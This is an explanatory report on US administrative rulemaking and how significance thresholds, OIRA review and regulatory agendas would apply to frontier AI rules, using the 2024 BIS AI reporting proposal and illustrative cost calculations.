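# Procedural rules for frontier AI regulation: significance thresholds and published regulatory agendas

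## What are administrative rules, and how would rules for frontier AI be made?

An administrative rule, or regulation, is a binding general requirement that a government agency makes using power granted by a statute. A legislature usually passes a statute in fairly broad terms, and an agency then writes the definitions, deadlines and technical limits. Agencies write many rules, and governments use procedures to decide how much analysis, review and public notice each one gets.

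Two of these procedures are significance thresholds and regulatory agendas. A significance threshold is a test, monetary or qualitative, that determines which rules get extra analysis, review or delay. A regulatory agenda is a published list of the rules an agency expects to propose or finish, with estimated dates. Both procedures predate any attempt to regulate artificial intelligence. They are relevant to AI now because several proposals for regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, would leave important details to an agency.

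### Statutes, rules and other instruments

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The clearest example for frontier AI is the European Union's AI Act, which creates a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU formally calls the Act a regulation, but it corresponds to a statute in American terms because the EU's legislature passed it.

An administrative rule comes from an agency and applies to everyone who fits its terms. In the United States, a valid rule binds the public and the courts as fully as a statute does, according to a 1987 appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). For example, on 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, announced a rule on remote access to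 the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models (BIS, 2026). US controls already restricted sales of such chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries.

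Guidance is an agency's published view of how it reads or will apply the law, and it is not itself binding. Before November 2026, BIS advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations because the seller shipped nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls that advice widely cited and the new rule a significant exception to it.

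Governments can also issue an order to a single company. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI developer Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He cited export control laws but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening. A legal commentary on Mondaq, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The department had lifted the order by 1 July, still without an explanation, as Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

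A voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, has begun signing such agreements with AI developers. The National Law Review reported in May 2026 that the center evaluates models under these agreements for national security risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Significance thresholds and agendas operate mainly on rules. A government that acts by letter or by agreement may meet neither.

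### What counts as a frontier model

There is no single legal definition of a frontier model. Most attempts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used that figure as a temporary threshold, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

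*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the practical advantages of using compute as a test. A developer can measure it, a regulator can verify it, and both can estimate it before training starts. Its weakness is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Rules with a threshold of 10^26 operations would apply to few companies. A training run of that size cost more than $100 million at 2024 prices, according to the same paper. That cost suggests the rules would cover closer to a dozen developers than a hundred, although there seems to be no official count. Some proposals narrow the group further. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, covered developers above 10^26 operations but put its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House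 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Why legislators leave the details to agencies

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date as training methods improve, because developers can then build equally capable models with less compute. The threshold starts to miss models that legislators meant to cover. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars also misses models that it would once have covered.

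California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how drafters have tried to deal with this. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a model of that size did in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient models trained with less compute. The final version dropped it and instead required a model to exceed both the compute threshold and a training cost of $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but the cost threshold would have been harder to update because only the legislature could have changed it.

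Agencies can usually revise a rule more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, and they tend to have more technical staff. But a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to some legal challenges that can defeat an agency's definition. The Congressional Research Service also describes two common complaints about delegation, that the officials who write rules answer less directly to voters and that they may depart from what Congress intended. Congress can reduce the second risk by writing more precise statutes, but this leaves the agency less room to adapt.

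Many laws therefore have Congress supply a general definition and an agency fill it in and keep it current. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide statute, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the responsible administrator declares to be one. A frontier AI statute could similarly let an agency designate models.

Suppose a statute requires developers to hire outside auditors, and a professional body publishes the standard that auditors should follow. An agency can adopt that standard in a rule, but it has to specify the version. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the agency has to amend its rule each time it wants to adopt a new version. Congress can write a statute that takes in future editions automatically, as it did when it referred to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work on medicines, in its definition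 of a "drug".

### From statute to court

A US agency needs authority from a statute to make a rule. It may act because Congress has ordered a rule by a certain date, because its own officials see a need, or because someone has asked for one. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs federal rulemaking, lets any interested person petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

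The regulatory agenda is part of this planning stage. Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, directs each agency to prepare an agenda of all the regulations it is developing or reviewing. According to a rulemaking flowchart by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, each entry must give at least an identifier number, a short summary, the legal authority for the action, any legal deadline and an official to contact. The government combines the agencies' agendas into the Unified Agenda. A rule keeps the same identifier from then on, so readers can match an agenda entry to the text published later. The chip rule, for instance, has the number 0694-AK50, which appears in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

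Agency staff then draft the text, which is subject to the main significance threshold. If the draft counts as a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866, the agency must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office within the Office of Management and Budget, before publication. OIRA also reviews the forms and surveys that agencies use to collect information from the public, according to the government's question-and-answer page, *Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. Agencies must also prepare a cost-benefit analysis for rules that meet the stricter test of being "economically significant", chiefly those with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year.

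Until 2025, most of this did not apply to independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had partly shielded from presidential control. Executive Order 14215 extended it to them, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains their new duties. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* notes an exception for the Federal Reserve.

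OIRA reviews the content of the rule and the quality of the analysis, checks that the rule fits the president's policies, and asks other agencies for their views. The public normally cannot read the draft at this stage but can see that OIRA has it. For example, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated 19 July, includes an Agriculture Department proposal on biotechnology products that OIRA received on 8 June. The list marks the proposal as not economically significant, which shows that OIRA also reviews rules below the $100 million threshold.

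After OIRA finishes its review, the agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. This begins the notice-and-comment procedure under section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The notice must describe the proceedings, cite the agency's legal authority, and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Since a 2023 amendment, it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

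Anyone may then submit data, views or arguments, usually through Regulations.gov and typically for at least 30 days. The agency must consider the comments and may change the rule in response. If the rule is significant, OIRA reviews it a second time. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and replies to the comments. The rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

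Section 553 has exemptions, including one for military and foreign affairs functions and one for "good cause". BIS issued the chip rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency receives comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

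The Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn agency rules. An agency must submit a rule to both houses before it can take effect, and members then have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning*. The resolution moves on a fast track, especially in the Senate, and cancels the rule if it becomes law. The Act also sets a second significance threshold for "major" rules, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* describes as those likely to have impacts of $100 million or more a year.

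Finally, anyone harmed by a rule can usually sue, and a judge can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. A court can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Rules on frontier AI would be especially open to challenge over statutory power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance, and Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining frontier AI could plausibly count as such a decision. The chip rule may face a similar argument. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently believing that it needed the legislation.

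### Two kinds of threshold

The 10^26 line is a coverage threshold, which determines which models or developers a rule applies to. The $100 million line is a significance threshold, which determines how much scrutiny the government gives the rule as a whole. A developer compares its own training run with the coverage threshold, but the agency and OIRA decide whether a rule is significant, normally before the text is public.

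A coverage threshold and a significance threshold can use the same number. The $100 million in SB 1047 was the cost of training one model, and it was one of the tests for whether the bill covered that model. The $100 million in Executive Order 12866 is a rule's yearly effect on the whole economy. A rule that covers only a few developers can still be significant. Five developers that each spent $20 million a year on compliance would together reach $100 million, while 2,000 small firms that each spent $10,000 would reach only $20 million.

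### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that covers developers above a threshold of 10^26 operations, is under revision, and the new version would reportedly let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and will take control in January, when bills that have not passed will lapse and must be reintroduced. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for safety duties on frontier developers, but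 considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress (2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). States have meanwhile gone ahead, according to speakers at a Washington panel (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and several, including California and New York, have frontier AI laws that are in force or about to take effect.

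## Which significance thresholds does the United States use, and what does each trigger?

Presidents have set some significance thresholds for federal rules by executive order, which a later president can change. Congress has set others by statute, which only a new statute can change. A rule can meet several thresholds, and each has its own consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* describes the requirements in Executive Order 12866 as the most important that presidents currently impose.

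### The four tests in Executive Order 12866

Section 3(f) of the White House's *Executive Order #12866* defines a "significant regulatory action" as one likely to result in a rule that may do any of the following:

1. Affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to the economy as a whole or one sector of it, to jobs, productivity or competition, to public health, safety or the environment, or to communities or governments at state, local or tribal level.
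2. Conflict seriously with something that another agency has done or is planning, or interfere with it in some other way.
3. Make a material change to the cost or revenue of user fees, loan programs, grants or entitlements, or to recipients' rights and duties under them.
4. Raise novel legal or policy issues that arise from legal mandates, the president's priorities or the principles in the order.

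A rule needs to meet only one of these tests. Officials call a rule that meets the first test "economically significant", although that test has two parts, either of which is enough, and only one is a dollar amount. A rule with a yearly effect of $20 million could still qualify if it materially harmed public health.

The $100 million threshold covers effects of all kinds, including benefits and transfers (payments that move money from one group to another), so many economically significant rules impose few costs on business. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists farm disaster payments and Medicare premiums among recent examples. A repeal can also qualify if it saves companies enough money.

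The fourth test is the most flexible and the most likely to matter in a new field such as AI. In April 2025, the White House told independent agencies in memorandum M-25-24 that OIRA would read this test alongside the major questions doctrine. A rule that raises serious questions about federalism or the separation of powers can therefore count as significant regardless of its cost.

The order exempts rules about an agency's own organisation and staff, rules on military or foreign affairs functions, and any other category of rules that OIRA chooses to exempt. But the military and foreign affairs exemption does not cover government purchasing or the import and export of non-defence goods, so OIRA can still review export controls on commercial products.

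### Who decides, and what follows

An agency sends OIRA a list of its planned rules and marks the ones it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to mark others as significant. Under the 1993 order, a rule the agency has not marked is exempt from review if OIRA doesn't respond in that time. OIRA can also waive review of a rule the agency did mark.

Under M-25-24, independent agencies must wait for OIRA to decide whether a rule is significant before they make a draft public, unless a statute requires earlier disclosure. The White House also told them not to rely on the labels in the Unified Agenda, which are preliminary. OIRA can still decide to review a rule that an agency listed there as "nonsignificant".

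If OIRA finds that a rule meets none of the four tests, the agency can publish it. The rule must still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act and any other applicable statute.

For a rule that is significant only under the second, third or fourth test, the agency must send OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits. The order does not require the agency to quantify those costs and benefits. The agency normally cannot publish the rule until OIRA finishes or waives its review, or until the review period, generally 90 days, runs out. After publication, the agency must identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion.

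An economically significant rule needs all of this and a fuller analysis. The agency must quantify the expected costs and benefits as far as it can. It must also assess reasonable alternatives, including nonregulatory ones, and explain why it prefers its own plan. Agencies usually present this as a regulatory impact analysis.

The method comes from Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An agency compares the rule with a baseline, its best estimate of what would happen without the rule. It then discounts future effects, giving them less weight than present ones, at both 3% and 7% a year. A benefit worth $100 million in ten years counts as about $74 million today at 3% and about $51 million at 7%, so the choice of rate matters most for rules whose benefits arrive late. The circular also sets its own threshold, requiring agencies to add a formal quantitative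 analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion.

OIRA can return a draft if it finds the analysis inadequate or the rule inconsistent with the president's policies. If the agency and OIRA can't settle a disagreement, the president decides, or the vice president does so at the president's request.

### The history of the $100 million figure

The $100 million threshold dates from Executive Order 12291, which President Reagan signed in February 1981. The order defined a "major rule" chiefly as one with a yearly effect of at least that amount, and it required agencies to prepare a regulatory impact analysis for each one. It also sent most other executive branch rules to OMB for review. Under this system, OIRA reviewed more than 2,000 drafts in a typical year.

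President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866 in 1993. He kept the $100 million figure but limited OIRA's review to significant rules, and the number of reviews fell to several hundred a year.

Neither president indexed the figure to inflation. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1993 and 2023, so $100 million in 2023 bought about as much as $47 million had in 1993. A rule that cost companies $50 million a year in 1993 would have cost them about $105 million in 2023 and crossed the threshold, even though its requirements were the same. A fixed figure therefore covers smaller and smaller rules over time, without any official deciding that it should. The economy also grew over those thirty years, which made $100 million a much smaller share of national output.

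Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the threshold. A low threshold makes agencies analyse more of their rules. But analysis and review take staff time, and if the threshold covers more rules every year, staff have less time for each one.

President Biden raised the figure to $200 million in April 2023 through *Executive Order 14094* (2023). Richard Revesz, then OIRA's administrator, said the change would concentrate the resources of OIRA and the agencies where they did the most good (Government Executive, 2023). The new figure had nearly the same purchasing power as $100 million in 1993. OIRA was also to adjust it every three years for changes in gross domestic product, which normally rises faster than prices because output grows too.

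The same order narrowed the fourth test so that a rule raising legal or policy issues would go to review only if the review would "meaningfully further" the president's priorities or the order's principles. OIRA's administrator also had to authorise each case.

These changes lasted less than two years. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also cancelled dozens of other orders, including Biden's order on AI. This restored the original fourth test and the $100 million figure, which is again not adjusted for inflation.

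### Major rules under the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 has its own threshold, the "major rule". OIRA's administrator decides whether a rule is major, and the statute gives three grounds:

- a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more
- a major increase in costs or prices for consumers, individual industries, government agencies or regions
- significant adverse effects on competition, employment, investment, productivity or innovation, or on the ability of US companies to compete with foreign ones

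This definition closely resembles the first test in Executive Order 12866, but the White House notes that a rule can be economically significant without being major, and the reverse. The two differed most between April 2023 and January 2025, because Biden's order raised the threshold in the first test to $200 million but could not change the figure in the statute. A rule with a yearly effect of $150 million was therefore major but fell below the new threshold.

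A major rule generally cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the *Federal Register* publishes it, whichever is later. Most other rules must wait only 30 days after publication. An agency can avoid the 60-day delay if it finds good cause to skip public comment. The president can also waive the delay by executive order on a few grounds, including emergencies and national security. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, must report on each major rule within 15 days, mainly on whether the agency followed the required procedures.

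Congress's power to disapprove a rule is separate from the 60-day delay and extends to any rule the Act covers, whether or not it is major. For example, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that members introduced resolutions in 2025 against plans for managing particular areas of federal land. An agency therefore cannot protect a rule from disapproval by keeping it small. If a resolution becomes law, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a later statute authorises it.

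Congress used the power repeatedly in 2025 to repeal Biden administration rules. American Action Forum's *2025 the year in regulation* estimates that these repeals cut regulatory costs by $4 billion, compared with nearly $130 billion in net savings from rules that agencies finalised that year.

### Narrower statutory triggers

Three other statutes require extra work on particular kinds of rule.

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 applies to rules that may require state, local and tribal governments together, or the private sector, to spend $100 million or more in one year. Congress indexed this figure to inflation, and it had reached about $187 million by 2025. The test counts only spending, so a rule with large benefits and modest compliance costs can be economically significant and still fall below the threshold.

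For a rule above the threshold, the agency must write a statement of the expected costs and benefits. It must also consider a reasonable number of alternatives, then choose the least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome one that achieves its aim, or explain why it did not. These duties apply only if the agency published a notice of proposed rulemaking, so they do not cover an interim final rule issued without one. They also do not apply to independent regulatory agencies, and M-25-24 confirms that the 2025 changes did not change this exemption.

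The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 protects small businesses, small non-profit organisations and small local governments. An agency that has to publish a proposed rule must analyse its effects on these groups and look for less burdensome alternatives. The agency head can avoid the analysis by certifying that the rule will not have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". The statute gives no figure for "significant" or "substantial", leaving much to the agency's judgment.

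A rule can require this analysis even if its total cost is fairly low. For example, a rule that cost 2,000 small firms $10,000 each per year would fall well short of the economic thresholds, but the agency might still be unable to certify. A costly rule that applied only to a few very large companies could meet those thresholds without requiring this analysis.

The Paperwork Reduction Act, passed in 1980 and rewritten in 1995, has the lowest numerical threshold. An agency needs OMB's approval before it puts the same questions, or the same reporting or record-keeping requirements, to ten or more people or organisations. OMB can approve a collection of information for up to three years and gives it a control number. If a form lacks a valid control number, the government generally cannot penalise someone for failing to complete it.

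An agency that wants to run an ordinary survey must publish two successive notices for comment before it gets approval. When the requirement is part of a rule, the agency takes comments on the paperwork and the proposal together. OMB's regulations treat any reporting requirement in a rule of general applicability as reaching ten people, even if fewer than ten companies currently have to comply. In practice, the ten-person test mainly exempts an agency that sends individual requests to nine companies or fewer.

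### Independent agencies and the ten-for-one order

Two executive orders from early 2025 made these thresholds more important. Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February, brought independent agencies' rules under OIRA review. Those agencies already contributed to the Unified Agenda. The order (Federal Register, 2025) exempts the Federal Reserve only for monetary policy, so the Federal Reserve's regulation of banks is now subject to review.

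M-25-24 required full compliance by 21 April 2025. Many multi-member commissions used to vote on a draft, release it and comment on it publicly. The memorandum requires them to send the draft to OIRA first, and commissioners should not disclose its contents during the review unless a statute requires it. It also counts guidance documents as regulatory actions, so a commission cannot avoid a decision on significance by issuing its policy as guidance.

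Executive Order 14192, signed on 31 January 2025, requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one. A similar policy in Trump's first term set the ratio at two to one. The order also limits costs (Federal Register, 2025). For fiscal year 2025, the total added cost of all new rules, minus savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026, OMB gives each agency its own cost allowance.

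The order also bars an agency from issuing a rule that was missing from the latest Unified Agenda, unless OMB's director approves it in writing or the law requires otherwise. Rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions are exempt from the entire order.

The order defines "regulation" very broadly, including memoranda, policy statements and agreements between agencies. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) narrows the definition for the ten-for-one requirement. A new action counts only if it is a significant rule or guidance document and has total costs above zero. The four tests from 1993 therefore now affect whether an agency needs to find ten repeals, as well as whether OIRA reviews the draft. This gives agencies another reason to argue that a new rule is not significant, although OIRA makes the final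 decision.

A new rule counts as regulatory only if it is significant, but any final action that reduces total costs counts as deregulatory, whether or not it is significant. *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the government's accounting for fiscal year 2025, reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. Because of the different standards, this ratio overstates how far agencies favoured repeal. Only 218 of the 646 deregulatory actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force.

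### How many rules qualify

Economically significant rules are a small part of federal rulemaking. Agencies issued 2,441 rules of all kinds in 2025, according to Dobkin and colleagues. Crews used past editions of the Unified Agenda to count the rules in the top category that agencies completed each year:

| President | Average completed per year |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 49 |
| Barack Obama | 69 |
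| Donald Trump (first term) | 73 |
| Joe Biden | 95 |

Inflation probably explains part of this increase, but it can't explain all of it. In 2024, when the threshold was $200 million, the count reached 116, the highest since at least 2016, so the Biden administration was evidently issuing more large rules.

These figures need caution because the agenda also lists withdrawn rules as completed. The 40 completed rules in the spring 2025 edition include a ban on menthol cigarettes, which the administration withdrew without issuing it. That edition listed 243 economically significant rules in total, of which 148 were in active development and 55 were long-term plans. Crews also found 60 major rules in it, apparently counting only completed ones, since he describes them as a larger group than the 40.

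The broader category of significant rules is several times larger. OIRA conducts several hundred reviews a year, which is a rough guide to the category's size, but it can review the same rule twice, first as a proposal and then in final form.

### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Who decides | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant rule: any of the four tests in Executive Order 12866 | OIRA, after the agency proposes a label | Assessment of costs and benefits; OIRA review before publication |
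| Economically significant rule: the first of those tests, including a yearly effect of $100 million or more | OIRA | The same review, plus a quantified analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives |
| Significant rule or guidance with total costs above zero (Executive Order 14192) | OIRA on significance; OMB on costs and exemptions | Ten repeals for each new action; a limit on added costs |
| Major rule: $100 million a year, a major price increase or serious harm to competition and similar interests (Congressional Review Act) | OIRA | 60-day delay; report by the Government Accountability Office |
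| Required spending of $100 million in a year, indexed to about $187 million by 2025 (Unfunded Mandates Reform Act) | The agency | Written statement; least burdensome option or an explanation |
| Significant impact on a substantial number of small entities (Regulatory Flexibility Act) | The agency head | Analysis of effects on small entities and of alternatives |
| Same questions or requirements for ten or more people or organisations (Paperwork Reduction Act) | The agency applies the test; OMB approves the collection | Public comment; OMB approval and a control number |

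## Would a frontier AI rule count as significant?

A rule for frontier AI developers would probably count as significant, but more likely because it was new than because it was expensive. The best evidence is a rule BIS proposed in September 2024, which would have required companies to report regularly on advanced AI models and on the computing clusters that can train them. BIS classified the proposal as significant, although it expected the reports to take only 5,000 hours a year across all companies.

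### The 2024 reporting proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. In January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it thought were developing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have turned that single survey into a continuing duty. A US company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

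- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

A cluster that just met the second threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs are slower, but BIS would still have learned from the cluster threshold which companies could train a covered model within weeks, even if they had not announced plans to do so.

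Companies would have emailed their notifications every quarter. BIS would then have sent each company questions, allowing 30 days to answer and seven more for any follow-up. The questions would have had to cover training activities, ownership of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), security against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws. BIS could have added other questions about safety, reliability or national security. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

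BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them large technology companies. If 15 companies had shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, describes the proposal as a dry, procedural measure that asked developers for little more than an occasional email, which understates the work of answering the questions. But Bullock also thought it might be the most significant AI regulation yet proposed in the United States. Companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, but decided what to share and when. Under the proposal, BIS would have chosen the questions, and a company that refused to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

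### How BIS classified it

The notice classifies the proposal as a "significant regulatory action" in one sentence. It does not identify the test the proposal met or include a dollar estimate of costs or benefits.

The money test is a very unlikely explanation. The threshold in September 2024 was $200 million, so each of the 5,000 hours would have had to cost $40,000 for the paperwork alone to reach it. The test for novel legal or policy issues fits much better, even in the narrower form it had under Biden.

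The proposal did raise a novel legal issue. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Section 705 lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. According to Bullock, the government had mainly used it for one-off studies of particular industries, and BIS wanted to use it for reports with no end date. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Act was for emergencies. Bullock considered this a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one, because Congress had written section 705 broadly and had expanded the definition of "national defense" over the years.

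The proposal did not meet the threshold for small businesses. The Commerce Department certified that it would have no significant impact on a substantial number of them, because few could afford enough computing power to fall under the rule.

The developers raised mostly practical points. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked BIS to ask only standardised questions relevant to national security. None of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle, so Bullock predicted that the requirements would survive unless the next administration abandoned them.

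On its first day, the next administration revoked Executive Order 14110, the main basis for the proposed BIS rule. Three days later, President Trump ordered a new AI plan aimed at American "global AI dominance", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. It is less clear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, which is missing from the Commerce Department's entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, a government list of actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025. The Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could try to use it for a similar rule.

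### Four illustrations

The BIS notice gives hours but no dollar figures, and it covers only one kind of duty. The following examples use assumed figures to show how other duties would compare with the current $100 million threshold. Only the value of a statistical life, in the last row, comes from government practice.

| Illustration | Calculation | Yearly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10 developers × 500 hours × $150 an hour | $0.75 million |
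| Audits | 8 developers × $5 million | $40 million |
| Release delay of 30 days | $50 billion in yearly revenue × 5% × 30/365 | About $205 million |
| Lower risk of a disaster | 1/1,000 × 10,000 deaths × $13.7 million | $137 million |

The reporting example uses the same total of 5,000 hours as the BIS estimate. Its cost is less than 1% of the threshold, and would still be far below it if the work took ten times as long. A duty to report dangerous test results could change what the government knows about a new model, but it would not count as significant under the monetary test.

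Annual audits by outside experts cost much more, but their total cost is also below $100 million. With eight developers, each audit would have to cost $12.5 million to reach that total. Because there are so few frontier developers, a rule can impose a heavy burden on every one of them and still have a modest total cost.

A rule that delays a model's release could cross the threshold even if it affects only one company. Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue has a new model that would raise its revenue by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year. If a rule makes the company wait 30 days before releasing the model, the company loses about $205 million in sales. A 15-day wait would be enough to cross the threshold.

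However, the $205 million figure assumes, among other things, that the company loses the sales for good. If the model sells for a full year whenever it comes out, the company receives the same $2.5 billion 30 days late, which costs it only about $14 million at a 7% discount rate. Which assumption is better depends on how quickly models become obsolete. If a model will lose most of its customers once a competitor releases a better one, its developer can't recover a lost month by selling it for a month longer.

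Another assumption is that the company would have released the model immediately without the rule. If it would have spent those 30 days on its own safety tests anyway, the rule causes no delay. Some customers might buy from a competitor during the wait. Their spending would still count towards the $100 million threshold as a transfer. But a cost-benefit analysis would not treat all of it as a loss to the country, because the competitor gains what the first company loses.

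Benefits can also make a rule economically significant. Suppose an AI disaster would kill 10,000 people, and a rule lowers the yearly chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the rule would prevent 10 deaths a year.

To convert deaths into dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the Department of Transportation's figure for 2024. The federal government has no single value, but any value above $10 million puts this example over the threshold.

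OIRA has advised that at least one of a rule's costs, benefits or transfers must reach $100 million on its own, so an agency can't add them together to meet the threshold. An audit rule with $40 million in costs and $70 million in benefits would fall short, even though the two total $110 million.

The same audit rule can thus be economically significant or not, depending on whether the agency counts release delays and rare disasters. The same is true of a repeal. Repealing the $40 million audit requirement would save companies too little to cross the threshold. But if the agency accepted that the audits prevented 10 expected deaths a year, the lost protection would make the repeal economically significant.

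### When the choice falls to officials

The "novel issues" test can cover rules that cost too little to meet the monetary test. There are few precedents for regulating frontier developers, so under the original wording, now back in force, almost any binding duty on them could qualify for as long as officials regarded the field as new.

The decision is therefore up to OIRA and the agency, and they do not treat all rules about advanced AI technology alike. A few months after the reporting proposal, BIS issued a rule on extra due diligence for sales of advanced computing chips. The spring 2025 Unified Agenda classified that rule as "Substantive, Nonsignificant", according to Federal Register data. The chip rule amended existing controls, while the reporting proposal created a new system, which may justify the difference. But a company or a member of the public could not have predicted either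 label from a dollar figure.

The first test also covers material harm to a sector, to competition or to jobs. "Material" has no numerical definition, so officials have discretion here too. A developer could argue that a release delay or an expensive audit causes such harm, particularly if it makes catching up harder for a smaller company.

The choice of test matters because only an economically significant rule needs a quantified analysis. The agency could publish the notice for the reporting proposal without an estimate of how much the reports would improve safety.

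The label could also make a cheap rule hard to issue today. Under the ten-for-one order, the $0.75 million reporting duty could need as many repeals as a rule that cost $1 billion. A rule like the BIS proposal might qualify for the order's national security exemption because it serves a defence purpose. A consumer protection agency that wanted the same reports would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

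### How Circular A-4 treats rare disasters

If a frontier AI rule needs a full analysis, Circular A-4 governs how the agency estimates the rule's effects. The version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to reinstate it.

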